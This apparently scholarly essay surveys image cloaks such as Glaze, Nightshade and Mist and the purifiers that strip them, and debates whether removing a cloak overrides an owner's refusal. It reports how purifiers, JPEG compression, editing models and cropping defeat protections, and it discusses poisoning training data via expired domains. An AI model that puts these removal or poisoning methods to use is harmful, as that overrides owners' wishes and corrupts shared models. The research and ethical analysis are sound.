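LightShed did worse in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with other methods. The researchers used LightShed to remove Mist from pictures of cats, then trained an image generator on the results. In more than 85% of comparisons, survey participants preferred the generator's output when it had been trained on pictures that had never been cloaked instead of those LightShed had cleaned. But the survey had only 15 participants and found no significant difference between never-cloaked pictures and uncleaned pictures cloaked with Mist. It is therefore better evidence that LightShed produced poor pictures than that Mist still protected them.

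Pleimling and colleagues' main finding is that specialised removal programs may no longer be needed. They took pictures protected with one of six schemes and gave them to ordinary image-editing models with a short request to remove noise. Only two of the schemes, UnGANable and Mist, are cloaks in the sense used here. The other four embed marks that let someone identify a picture or trace its use.

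| Scheme | What the researchers measured | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable (prevents face manipulation) | Rebuilt faces that match the real person | 0% | 78% |
| Mist (prevents style mimicry) | Imitations with Van Gogh among a classifier's top three guesses | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| SIREN (traces use in training) | Generated pictures traced to marked training data | 100% | 1.6% |
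| PRC (watermark) | Watermarks detected | 100% | 26% |
| Tree-Ring (watermark) | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68% |
| VINE (watermark) | Watermarks detected | 100% | 88% |

The starting figure for UnGANable is zero because the researchers first discarded every face that it failed to protect. The Mist result looks weaker under a stricter test, since the classifier's top prediction was Van Gogh for only 4.1% of the imitations. Newer and larger editing models generally removed cloaks more effectively than older ones, so cloaks already in circulation may become easier to remove.

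*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EditorClean, a purifier built from an image model whose architecture differs from those most cloaks target. Cloaks often transfer poorly between architectures, so this model can redraw a cloaked picture without the perturbation disrupting the result. The researchers tested EditorClean on six cloaks designed to prevent AI editing, including PhotoGuard and Mist, using 2,100 editing tasks. They measured how closely each edit matched the same edit of the uncloaked picture.

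EditorClean improved the match by 3 to 6 decibels on a standard scale (PSNR), cutting the average squared error per pixel by about 50 to 75%. It also reduced FID, a measure of how much two collections of pictures differ, by 50 to 70%. With the AdvPaint cloak, PSNR rose from 13.8 to 19.4. When the researchers ran uncloaked pictures through EditorClean, edits of the results scored 19.6. Almost all of the remaining error therefore came from the purifier's own redrawing rather than from the cloak.

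### Cloaks designed to survive purification

The Glaze Project tested noisy upscaling and confirmed that it had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. It responded with Glaze 2.1, which contains what the team called "short term tweaks" to make the cloak more resistant. The team says protection still varies by artist and is weakest for smooth surfaces, clear colours and styles that image models have already learned well, such as anime. It planned a stronger update, but in May 2026 the Glaze website still offered version 2.1.

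The team also argued that noisy upscaling destroys part of the style a mimic wants to copy, because removing more of Glaze means replacing more of the artist's own detail. This agrees with the mathematics of noise, and the team's examples showed visible damage to faces and textured art. The objection should matter most for painters whose style lies in their brushwork. For the ten artists in Hönig's study, however, the lost detail did little harm to the imitations on average, since raters chose the purified ones more than 40% of the time.

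AntiPure, a cloak for photographs of faces, targets the purifier itself. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* explains why this is difficult. The purifier has no encoder to attack, and it does not train on the cloaked picture, so the picture cannot poison its training. It also adds too little noise for a cloak to change the overall structure of the picture. AntiPure therefore concentrates on fine detail, which the purifier controls less well, and interferes with how the purifier adjusts its denoising to the amount of noise left.

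The researchers purified cloaked photos, used DreamBooth to fine-tune an image generator on them, and scored how closely the generated faces resembled the real person. A lower score means the cloak protected the person better.

| Purification steps | Anti-DreamBooth | AntiPure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Without any cloak or purification, the score was 0.69. AntiPure starts out weaker than the older cloak and gets stronger as purification continues, but even its best score is not far below 0.69. According to the paper, AntiPure cannot distort a face's overall structure after purification. It aims only to leave enough flaws for people to recognise a fake. It also requires full access to the purifier's internal workings, which somebody posting a photo would rarely have.

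Another idea is to put the perturbation into low frequencies, meaning gradual changes across large areas, because purifiers mainly replace fine detail. VINE does this with its watermark, which held up best in Pleimling and colleagues' tests. But they found that its changes were concentrated near the edges of the picture, and cropping away 0.7% of the image reduced detection from 100% to 6.6%. They still consider low frequencies promising if someone can avoid this flaw. However, a cloak has to keep misleading a model, whereas VINE only has to remain detectable. Broad changes are also easier to notice in the artist's picture than fine detail, which is one reason AntiPure avoids altering low frequencies.

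Pleimling and colleagues also tried including their own denoiser when computing protections, so that the protections would account for removal. They tested this version of UnGANable on 17 faces whose protection they had previously removed, and the denoiser still defeated it on 83% of them. With SIREN, the redesigned marks did not survive at all. In both cases, adding the denoiser made the search for a good perturbation unstable.

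### Why the person who cloaks is at a disadvantage

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that better cloaks cannot solve the underlying problem, because people must commit to a cloak when they post a photo. They describe facial recognition as a game played over many rounds. In each round, people post cloaked photos, and a company collects them and then decides how to train its model. If the company discovers a method that defeats last year's cloaks, it can use that method on last year's photos and ignore everything posted since. Newer cloaks do not prevent this, because faces change slowly enough that a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

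The company may not even have to look for such a method, because an ordinary software upgrade could defeat a cloak even if the company had never heard of cloaks. The researchers tested cloaks against ordinary advances in face recognition, using more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They repeated each experiment 20 times, with a different person cloaking their photos each time. Fawkes, released in July 2020, was ineffective against MagFace, a recognition model released in March 2021. LowKey, released in January 2021, failed against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released that same month.

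A company that knows about cloaks has a further advantage. It can study the public cloaking programs, but people who use those programs cannot inspect the company's private model to check whether their cloaks worked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that giving each user's cloak secret random settings might make the programs less useful for a company to study. Nobody had designed such a cloak when they wrote, and it would still be vulnerable to a company that waited for better models.

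At run time, the person altering the input can sometimes act after the AI's operator. Someone can change their appearance to fool a camera system that is already in place, and change it again when the operator updates the system. Someone who cloaks a photo against AI editing lacks this advantage, even though editing also happens at run time, because whoever downloads the photo can choose the editor later.

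Artists face much the same problem as people who cloak photos of their faces. Hönig and his co-authors point out that an older version of a picture may remain in an internet archive after the artist posts a better-protected one. The Glaze Project replies that artists understand this and will cloak their pictures again as the tools improve. It compares Glaze to antivirus programs and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The analogy is imperfect because a new version of Glaze doesn't protect copies that others already have, whereas an antivirus update protects the computer it runs on.

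Temporary protection can still be worthwhile for an artist who needs this year's commissions and would have to post her work anyway. The risk is greater for people who post pictures they would otherwise have kept offline. Both research teams warn that cloaks may give such people a false sense of security and leave them less protected than if the tools had never existed.

### Incidental and deliberate removal

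Zhao and colleagues note that someone can defeat a cloak without trying to, because ordinary processing can be enough. They cloaked works by three artists, taught an image generator each style, and used a classifier to check whether the generated pictures had the right style. With the cloak Mist, the classifier recognised the style in 0.7% of pictures. After the researchers saved the cloaked works as JPEGs, a common compressed format, it recognised the style in 90.3%, compared with 99.7% for uncloaked works. For AdvDM, another cloak, compression raised the rate from 9% to 66%.

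A website that compresses uploads could therefore strip much of Mist's protection before any developer downloads the picture. Compression was less effective in the editing tests, where the cloaks were twice as strong and EditorClean restored more of the quality. These tests did not include Glaze, which survives compression, according to the Glaze Project. The 30% result for Glaze shows that its protection can weaken even when nobody processes the pictures, which is different from compression removing the cloak.

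Some newer editing systems don't need a separate removal step. Zhao and colleagues gave pictures cloaked against Stable Diffusion 1.5 to five other editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro. All five edited them about as well as uncloaked pictures. Someone using one of these services might never discover that the owner had tried to prevent the edit.

LightShed is a clear case of deliberate removal, because its makers had to generate cloaked pictures to train it, and it has no other purpose. Denoising and upscaling are harder to classify, since people also use them to improve grainy or small photographs. A company can use the same program to remove cloaks on purpose or remove them incidentally while improving pictures. To tell whether a removal was deliberate, an investigator would need evidence of what the developer knew, such as internal messages or a cloak detector in the code.

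These studies show that companies could purify training data, but not whether any do, because none of them examined a company's training pipeline. The slower methods take so much computing time that a developer is unlikely to run them on everything it collects. EditorClean takes about a minute per picture on one graphics card from 2020, and IMPRESS takes about 12 minutes. At one minute each, the 12.8 billion images in CommonPool would take a single card roughly 24,000 years. A large company has many faster processors, but it would still save a great deal of computing time by detecting cloaked files first and purifying only those. JPEG compression takes almost no computing time, so at that scale cloaks that are sensitive to it are more likely to disappear incidentally.

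## Whether a cloak expresses a refusal

Even a cloak that developers can easily remove may be evidence of what its owner wants. A cheap padlock won't stop anyone with bolt cutters, but whoever cuts it knows that the owner meant to keep people out. Whether a cloak shows a refusal in the same way depends on what counts as refusing. Philosophers have written more about consent than about refusal, so this section starts with consent.

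### Consent as a state of mind or an act

When someone lends a friend her car, she releases him from a duty not to use it. Philosophers agree that consent has this effect, but they disagree about what the lender has to do to consent. According to the mental view, she only has to make up her mind. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, defines consent as the mental state of waiving one's objection to an act. The lender's words and gestures are evidence of that state. Such evidence affects how much blame people deserve for acting, but not whether she has consented. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept that nobody can make a promise without communicating it, but deny that the same is true of consent.

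According to the behavioural view, a private decision isn't enough for consent. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, holds that consent always requires some public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high this behaviour has to be communication. One of Dougherty's examples is about a related act, giving up property. Harriet leaves her scarf at Ian's party, and he writes to tell her. She decides it isn't worth fetching and doesn't reply, but later changes her mind and asks for it back. Dougherty thinks the scarf is clearly still hers to claim, which it wouldn't be if her private decision had been enough to give it up.

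Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, takes a position in between. He imagines a parent who watches on a security camera as an estranged son takes money from the parent's car. The parent doesn't want the son to become a thief, so silently consents. Renzo argues that the son is then not stealing, but still wrongs his parent by taking the money without seeking permission. Renzo calls this kind of consent "defective" because it leaves the son with something to make up for, perhaps by apologising.

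Suppose a painter posts a Glazed picture and tells nobody about the cloak. On the mental view, she hasn't consented to AI training, because she hasn't waived her objection to it. The cloak is evidence of her objection, but a developer who never checks for cloaks doesn't have that evidence. On the behavioural view, she hasn't consented either, unless posting a picture in public already expresses permission to train on it. The two views differ only for a painter who privately wouldn't mind.

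What a cloak adds depends on the rule that applies when an owner has said nothing. If developers need permission to train on a picture, training without it is wrong whether or not the painter used a cloak, and the cloak only makes it harder to plead ignorance. If anyone may train on whatever is public, the painter's objection puts no one under a duty. Some laws let developers use a work until its owner objects. Refusal matters most under this kind of rule, so it is crucial there whether a cloak counts as an objection.

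### Whether a hidden change can refuse anything

In *Permissive consent* (2016), Neil Manson argues that people who consent intend others to recognise that they are consenting, so nobody can consent in the mind alone. If refusal works the same way, a cloak that its maker hopes nobody will notice does not express a refusal.

Glaze hides its changes from viewers because visible changes would spoil the picture. The artist has no reason to hide them from a developer who would respond by leaving the picture alone. Viewers can't see a metadata tag either, and a tag is an ordinary way to state a refusal. But a tag has an agreed meaning, which a cloak does not yet have.

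Developers who scrape the web don't ask for permission, which makes it harder to call a cloak a refusal. Caponetto (2023), in *The pragmatic structure of refusal*, argues that a refusal is always a reply to something like an offer, an invitation or a request, though the request may be unspoken. In one of her examples, a boss asks her intern for coffee every morning, and one day he says "No" before she asks. Caponetto counts this as refusing her habitual request. Artists who cloak their work are also responding to a habit, but the habit is taking work without asking. By Caponetto's standard, a cloak is therefore closer to a "no trespassing" notice than to a refusal. This matters little to the painter's complaint, since a notice can forbid the same use before anyone asks.

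It matters more whether anyone has to understand the cloak. Philosophers call a listener's recognition of what a speaker is doing "uptake". Mikkola's *Illocution, silencing and the act of refusal* (2011) discusses a dispute in which Rae Langton and Jennifer Hornsby hold that a refusal requires uptake and Alexander Bird denies it. Harrison and Tanter (2024) warn in *Whose Uptake Matters?* that if the listener's uptake decides, someone who said "no" might count as having consented against her will. If the same rule applied to cloaks, a developer could prevent everyone from refusing by never looking for them. A more plausible requirement is that a developer who made a reasonable effort would find the cloak and understand it. Nightshade and Glaze may meet this requirement, because both are well known and researchers have published ways to detect them, but an obscure cloak that no detector can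 find does not.

### Sign, lock or reprisal

People who post cloaked work may want to state a refusal, prevent AI use of the work, or damage the model of anyone who uses it anyway. Daniel Howe's *Surveillance Countermeasures* describes a similar mix of aims, which it calls expression, protection and subversion, in tools that feed false data to surveillance systems. Howe and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built one such tool, TrackMeNot, which hides a person's web searches among automatically generated ones. AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks on every advertisement it blocks, serves all three aims. It lets the user voice her frustration, hides which ads interest her, and makes advertisers doubt the clicks they are paying for.

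Expression and protection can conflict. Howe points out that if a company could never tell the false data from the real, it might not know that anyone was protesting. Some people protest openly instead. Smart (2021), in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning*, describes the Dazzle Club, whose members walk through London wearing makeup designed to confuse face recognition. They do this mainly to protest against its use by the police, and passers-by can see the makeup whether or not it fools a camera. A Glazed picture doesn't convey an objection to its viewers, but it does to a developer with a detector, because people have little reason to run Glaze unless they object to some use of AI. It remains a sign of that objection even when the developer can easily strip it, just as a notice counts even if anyone could tear it down.

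The theory behind TrackMeNot suggests that a cloak is more a means of protection than a message. Nissenbaum and Finn Brunton call the tactic obfuscation, which means producing misleading or ambiguous data to confuse whoever collects it. They recommend it in *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis* (2011) for a world in which "refusal is not a practical option", since people have to hand over data to take part in ordinary life. Nissenbaum explains in The Christian Science Monitor's *How to hide your digital trail in plain sight* that she needed Google to answer her searches but had no way to tell it "Don't do it" when it logged them. If people obfuscate because they can't refuse, a cloak looks like a substitute for a refusal.

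However, Nissenbaum's problem was that Google didn't have to listen, and artists make the same complaint. In *Helping Artists Fight Back Against AI Piracy* (2024), an episode of the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, Zhao calls opt-out lists a "mirage of consent" and argues that companies can ignore their own lists without anyone outside being able to prove it. Someone who fits a lock because people kept ignoring the sign on her door is still objecting, and in the same way most cloaks are also evidence of a refusal.

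Smart contrasts altering data with withholding it. People withhold data when they block trackers, leave a platform in protest or join a "data strike", an organised boycott meant to pressure a technology company. Painters can't easily do this, because they need people to see their work. Painters who cloak a picture are trying to withhold it from models alone.

The sign and lock readings imply different complaints. If a cloak is a sign, a developer disregards it by training on the picture, even if the cloak is left in place and the model is insensitive to it. If a cloak is only a lock, the owner can complain only if the developer breaks it. The sign reading fits the painter's grievance better, because she cares whether a model learns from the picture, not what happens to the pixels on somebody else's computer.

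Nightshade comes closest to a reprisal. Zheng told Big Brains that the team thinks of it as a "copyright enforcer" and said, "If you use the data ethically, your model is fine." The damage therefore depends on the act the artist objects to, which makes Nightshade a deterrent rather than vandalism for its own sake.

Nightshade is still an odd reprisal. Corrupting even one concept takes dozens of treated pictures or more, so a painter with a handful of works can seldom punish anyone alone. Much of the harm would fall on people who use the model and had no part in the scraping. Because the user guide advises artists not to label treated pictures, a developer gets no warning about any particular file. The publicity around Nightshade warns developers in general, but this is worse notice than a visible mark on each treated picture would be.

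Nightshade still expresses a refusal, even though it can also be read as a reprisal. A developer who detects it in a picture has good evidence that the owner objects, and can avoid the damage by leaving the picture out of the training data. Howe similarly observes that if an advertising network ignored all clicks from AdNauseam's users, those users would be free of the system they object to.

*Hiding in Plain Sight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists four moral objections to obfuscation that Brunton and Nissenbaum answer: dishonesty, waste, free riding and data pollution. Data pollution is the most serious objection to Nightshade, and it may be a good reason for artists not to use the tool. But that doesn't by itself make it permissible for a developer to clean a poisoned picture and train on it.

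### The argument from refusal

The case against removing a cloak runs as follows:

1. The person may refuse this use of her work or image.
2. The cloak shows that she refuses it.
3. Whoever removes the cloak knows this, or should know it.
4. Someone who removes the cloak and goes ahead with the use therefore overrides her refusal, and so wrongs her.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 1. Painters have always studied other painters' work without asking, and many people think that learning from public works needs no consent. If the same is true of models, developers do not wrong the painter by ignoring her wish that they leave her work alone.

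One reply is that permission is always limited. Manson's encyclopedia entry *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of a woman who lets one person into her home without giving anyone else permission to enter. Similarly, a painter who invites people to look at a picture hasn't invited companies to build a product with it. But this reply assumes that the painter has a right over what others learn from her work, just as the woman has a right to keep people out of her home. The objection is that the painter has no such right.

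A better reply is that a model's learning affects the artist differently from a student's, because a student who copies her style can't supply thousands of customers with it the next day. On Big Brains, Zhao describes the artist Kelly McKernan, whose name the image generator Midjourney suggested to users as a style to try, and whose income then fell rapidly. A single case told by a campaigner doesn't establish what caused the loss, but it shows what an artist might be trying to protect. The interest in protecting it is strongest when someone tunes a model on her work in particular, and weakest when her picture is one of billions in a training set. Premise 1 is therefore more secure for the uses that Glaze is designed to prevent than for general training.

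The case is stronger for photographs of people than for paintings, which painters post so that people will look at them. Passers-by may look through an open window, but this doesn't entitle them to get past a drawn curtain. A person who cloaks her face against recognition is likewise covering something she has reason to keep private.

One objection to premise 2 is that a cloak doesn't specify which use its owner refuses. An artist who Glazes a picture may object only to style mimicry, or to all training, and she might be glad if an app described the picture to a blind person. The kind of cloak narrows this down, since PhotoGuard exists to prevent editing and Glaze to prevent mimicry. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* illustrates how Dougherty's later book would interpret an unclear permission. A host tells her guest to bring his dog, which she believes is a golden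 retriever. The dog is a Labrador, but her invitation still covers it because the public meaning of her words outweighs what she had in mind.

By the same test, a Glazed picture publicly means at least "do not imitate this style", and any wider reading is partly guesswork. Whether doubt should count against the developer or the owner again depends on the starting rule. If the developer needs permission, an unclear sign doesn't give it, but if the developer may proceed until the owner objects, a cloak may exclude only the uses it plainly targets.

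Someone other than the owner may also have applied the cloak. Caponetto holds that only a person with authority over something can give or refuse permission to use it. If Matt asks Clare for the laptop on her desk, and it belongs to Anna, Clare has no authority to refuse permission. An admirer might cloak a picture before reposting it, or a prankster might cloak a scan of a Rembrandt. A cloak is therefore evidence of the owner's refusal rather than proof, but it is fairly good evidence because few people will spend minutes or hours processing a picture in which they have no stake. A developer who wrongly leaves the picture out usually loses one training example.

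Finally, the owner may change her mind after the cloak is finished, and the cloak won't show it. On Dougherty's view of the scarf case, Harriet's private change of mind has no effect until she expresses it. This suggests that a painter's refusal would stand until she posts a clean copy or gives permission in some other way. On the mental view, a developer who used the file after she changed her mind would not wrong her, but would still deserve blame for relying on luck.

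The opposite change is harder. A painter who posted clean pictures years ago and now objects can't cloak the copies that others have saved. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, agrees with Dougherty that people can withdraw consent even if the other party doesn't understand them. The painter still has to express the withdrawal somehow. Zhao suggests that artists replace old pictures online with treated ones, because developers keep looking for fresh data. A developer who holds both versions would then have evidence of the painter's present wishes. Training on the clean copy would get around her refusal without removing the cloak from the treated one.

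That possibility also shows that premise 4 is imprecise. The argument is about using a work despite a refusal, and removing a cloak isn't wrong in itself. A researcher who strips a cloak to test it and then deletes the result hasn't used the picture in the way its owner refused. A developer can also override a refusal without removing the cloak, by choosing an older copy or by training a model that ignores perturbations. Removal matters mainly because it makes it hard for the developer to claim not to have noticed the refusal.

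### Blame for incidental and deliberate removal

Premise 3 concerns what the remover knows. Dougherty separates whether an act is permissible from how bad it is. Stealing a pear and murdering someone are both impermissible, but murder is far worse. If a developer needed the painter's permission, training on her picture without it was impermissible whether the cloak was removed by accident or on purpose, but how much the developer is to blame can still vary a great deal.

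If a website compresses every upload and a developer later downloads a picture that has lost all trace of its cloak, neither the website's operator nor the developer has knowingly overridden a refusal, and the developer had no sign to notice. But a developer who resizes every picture, knowing that this weakens some cloaks, foresees the loss as a side effect and could have checked for cloaks first. If the developer picks a compression setting because it defeats cloaks, the removal is deliberate. The clearest case is a developer who runs a detector and purifies whatever it flags, because once a picture is flagged, the developer has the knowledge that premise 3 requires.

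Renzo's example of the son also illustrates that indifference can be wrong in itself. A company that purifies everything it collects without caring who objects disrespects even the owners who wouldn't have minded.

Such a company might prefer not to know and tell its engineers not to run a detector. The "Due Diligence Principle" in Dougherty's later book rules out this excuse. As Ichikawa sets it out, an act falls within someone's consent only if the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting their consent that way, including the evidence that the person acting would have had after making the inquiries they ought to make. If the company ought to have run the detector, what the detector would have found counts against the company.

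Ichikawa thinks this conflates two wrongs. He imagines you asking to use his back yard while he is away. He says yes, but a passing train drowns out his answer. Under Dougherty's principle, his consent doesn't yet cover the visit. Ichikawa thinks it does, so if you go ahead without checking, you wrong him by being reckless about his rights, but you don't violate them. Likewise, a company that avoids finding out whether owners consent would be reckless about every picture it collected, but would violate the rights only of owners who hadn't consented. The company has no excuse under either view.

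How much a developer has to check is less clear. Woodard objects that the principle is extremely demanding, because people have to weigh the effort of investigating against the harm of getting it wrong. A company that already runs several filters over billions of pictures could probably afford to add one for well-known cloaks. A hobbyist who tunes a model on one painter's work may have no detector, but can read what the painter's website says about AI. Ignorance is a better excuse when the cloak is new and nobody has published a way to detect it.

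### Whether the absence of a cloak counts as consent

If a cloak expresses a refusal, a developer might argue that people who post uncloaked work have agreed to its use. Dougherty thinks merely failing to protest is too ambiguous to be consent. Long silence can sometimes matter, since someone who leaves her scarf unclaimed for long enough eventually gives it up, but only if others could reasonably expect her to claim it during that time. She has to know there is something to respond to and have a way to respond.

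Many people who post pictures meet neither condition. Zhao expects that most artists will never hear of tools like his, won't know how to use them or won't have the computing power. Knodel and Hingle (2025), in *The Ghibli-Style AI Trend Shows Why Creators Need Their Own Consent Tools*, argue that most people don't know how to express such preferences online, even where they have the option. Their example is Bluesky, a social network that proposed letting users state whether others could train AI on their posts. Many users thought Bluesky was planning to do the training itself. No one could have used Glaze before March 2023, so a missing cloak is no evidence of what people wanted if they posted their work earlier and never returned to it. And a picture that reaches a developer without a cloak may have lost it when a website compressed the file.

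Consent also has to be voluntary. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, explains that this rules out agreements obtained through coercion or an unfair bargaining advantage. According to Zhao, many small websites have to choose between a small fee for their data and nothing, because AI companies will take it anyway. An artist who has to post her work to find customers, and who can't enforce an opt-out, has even less bargaining power, so her silence is weak evidence that she agrees.

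The absence of a cloak could mean more if cloaking became universal. Dougherty suggests that the ethics of property depend partly on convention, and a society could adopt the convention that uncloaked pictures are free for AI use. In circles where most artists use Glaze, a developer might assume that the others don't mind AI use. But such a convention would turn an optional protection into a chore for everyone who posts a picture, and it would penalise people who had never heard of cloaking.

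Some people who post uncloaked pictures don't mind if AI developers use them. On the mental view, these people may have consented, but the developer can't tell them apart from people who object and don't know what to do about it. On the behavioural view, even the people who don't mind haven't consented. Ichikawa recounts Dougherty's example of a car owner who is happy for others to use his property but has never said so. A stranger who breaks into the car and drives it still acts without the owner's consent.

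A law may nevertheless allow developers to use any work whose owner hasn't objected, but developers who relied on that law couldn't truthfully say that the owners had agreed.

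## Why developers harden models, and whom hardening affects

### The security case

Even a developer who accepts that cloaks express a refusal has reasons to harden its models, or make them more robust, because many people who alter inputs aren't refusing anything. Stickers on a stop sign may lead a self-driving car to read it as a speed limit sign, and someone who keeps adjusting an abusive image may eventually get it past a website's filter. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) give spam, phishing and credit card fraud as further examples in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. If a criminal can make fraudulent charges look normal to the model that screens them, the bank or its customers lose the money.

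Corrupting a shared model harms people who have no dispute with its developer. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, to post racist tweets. They needed no technical skill, and Raff and colleagues ask how much worse such attacks could be if software found a model's weaknesses automatically.

Models that learn from the web are exposed to strangers in other ways. Public image datasets list the web addresses of pictures, and some of these addresses are on domains that have lapsed and that anyone can buy. Nicholas Carlini, one of Hönig's co-authors, describes buying enough expired domains to control 0.01% of several popular datasets, in a passage that Whiles quotes in *expired domains again*. In LAION-400M, that share is about 40,000 of roughly 400 million pictures, which might not be enough to corrupt a concept. In one of the Nightshade team's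 tests, corrupting a concept took poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the clean ones, a share 200 times as large. An attacker would do better to buy sites that specialise in one subject, such as a defunct dog breeder's.

In MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, Zhao acknowledges that people might abuse data poisoning, but says they would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to the larger models. This is only a modest obstacle, because one attacker with enough computers can produce as many poisoned pictures as thousands of artists. In the part of the article that Muffett (2023) reposted, Vitaly Shmatikov, a professor at Cornell, warned that although nobody had yet seen such attacks on modern models in practice, they could be just a matter of time, and researchers knew of no robust defence. LightShed has since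 provided one against Nightshade.

A developer can't accept poisoned images from artists while blocking them from vandals, because both can make them with the same free program, Nightshade. If the developer left its model vulnerable to Nightshade out of respect for artists, anyone with a grudge could exploit the weakness. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that attackers can construct inputs that produce the specific results they want. Salman and colleagues' proposal to keep new models vulnerable to old cloaks is less dangerous, because the worst a stranger could do with PhotoGuard is make a picture hard to edit.

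The security case for hardening a model is strong when many people depend on it and a successful attack would hurt them. But that case does not show that a developer is entitled to train on an artist's picture, because the developer can also avoid the poison by leaving cloaked files out of training.

### When hardening pays

Raff and colleagues doubt that most companies need robust models at all. Robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs. They compare the two kinds of model with a simple formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that attackers have altered, and z the accuracy that the company gives up by hardening. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model does no worse on altered inputs than on others. If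 all errors cost the same, and the company ignores the cost of training, hardening pays when

z < Ap

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks affect 1% of inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

Errors that attackers cause may cost far more than ordinary ones. Raff and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who obtains a loan and moves the money to a country that won't help to recover it. If such an error costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the same assumptions give

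z < kpA / (1 − p + kp)

For k = 10, the company can give up 8.7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 0.95. A missed stop sign can kill someone, so k is very large for a car.

The formula includes only costs to the company. Suppose half of the altered inputs to a face recogniser come from people who don't want it to identify them. The operator would count every one of these inputs as an attack and every failure to recognise these people as an error, even though they wanted it to fail.

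### The protester and the bank robber

The security case starts from the fact that an altered input doesn't reveal its maker's motive. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) use the same fact to argue that engineers who secure a facial recognition system may unintentionally help to suppress dissent. The system can't tell whether someone in a mask is a protester or a bank robber, so if it can identify people wearing masks, it identifies both. In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a challenge to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues object that DARPA never specified who would be doing the deceiving.

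The people these systems process seldom have a say in how the systems work. To opt out of Clearview's database, a person had to send the company a picture of their government ID. Altering a photo is one of the few ways to refuse without giving such a company more information.

Albert and colleagues list several attacks that may do good. Photographers could perturb pictures of a protest so that software doesn't pick out the faces. Someone could probe a recognition model to find out whether her photo was in its training data, which might help her bring a court case. Probing a lender's model may be one of the few ways to discover whether it bases decisions on race or gender. Blocking these techniques protects the system from thieves but also makes its operator harder to hold to account.

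They also worry that an arms race over evasion could lead to more invasive surveillance, and imagine the following sequence:

1. Protesters wear masks, and the state improves its software to recognise partly covered faces.
2. Protesters wear clothing with patterns that confuse the software, and the state hardens it with a publicly available toolkit.
3. Protesters try 3D-printed glasses that fool the hardened software.
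4. The state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

In the last step of this hypothetical, the state turns to gait recognition to counter the glasses. That step doesn't quite support the argument against hardening, because a vendor that had refused to harden the software might only have made the state switch sooner. The scenario does show that hardening makes refusal harder. Anyone can put on a mask, but making the glasses takes equipment and expertise, and disguising one's walk for a whole day is difficult.

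Albert and colleagues recommend that vendors of machine learning systems:

- commit to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights
- agree on industry standards for transparency and for checking the human rights effects of their products
- refuse customers with poor human rights records
- refuse to help customers harden systems against people such as protesters under an authoritarian government
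- build products that log how customers use them and what attacks occur, or that shut down when they detect misuse

They also urge engineers to ask how customers will use the products they secure. Most of these ideas come from efforts to restrain the spyware industry, where, as they concede, voluntary measures have had limited success against systematic abuse.

The rules about customers are the most practical, because a vendor can often find out who will run a system but not why a stranger is wearing a mask. Logging attacks could backfire if the customer is a police force that persecutes dissidents, because the logs would give it a record of everyone who tried to evade its cameras.

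### What researchers assume about attackers

*Adversarial for Good?* (2021) investigates why researchers who study attacks on machine learning so rarely build tools for people who want to resist it. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required papers to include impact statements describing the work's possible good and bad effects on society. The study's four researchers searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for terms such as "robust", "poison" and "attack", and found 154. They kept the 91 that dealt with adversaries who interfere with a model's functioning, and 88 of these had impact statements. All four classified the 16 papers that the conference had chosen as spotlights. Two classified each of the others, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

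| What the impact statement does | Yes | No | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats robustness as good in itself | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Treats attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 | 8 | 42 |
| Mentions harm to society other than security risks | 13 | 75 | 0 |
| Mainly restates conclusions or future work | 58 | 30 | 0 |

70% of the statements treated robustness as good in itself, or 85% of those that the researchers could classify. The corresponding figures for the view that attackers are bad are 43% and 83%. Military funders supported 32 of the 91 papers and companies supported 28, but authors generally didn't discuss how funding might affect their work's impact.

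Impact statements are better evidence of how researchers justify their work when a conference requires them to than of what they believe. Researchers wrote them for submissions they wanted the conference to accept, and two thirds of the statements added little to the paper's own conclusions. Someone who writes that robustness will make cars safer may not think it equally welcome in a surveillance camera. The sample is also selective, because a search for titles containing "robust" will mostly find people who consider robustness worth working on. The omissions are still informative, since the conference had explicitly asked about negative outcomes and 43 of the 88 statements mentioned none.

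Some newer papers take a different view, though they are too few to show how opinion in the field has changed. Raff and colleagues reject robustness as a default, but because of its cost to companies rather than its effect on the people who resist them. They recognise, however, that poisoning can be a defence against data theft. Hönig and colleagues regard most people who mimic artists with AI as ill-intentioned, because these mimics ignore artists' requests. Foerster and colleagues call LightShed a "depoisoning attack". These researchers still divide people into attackers and defenders, but count the artists as defenders.

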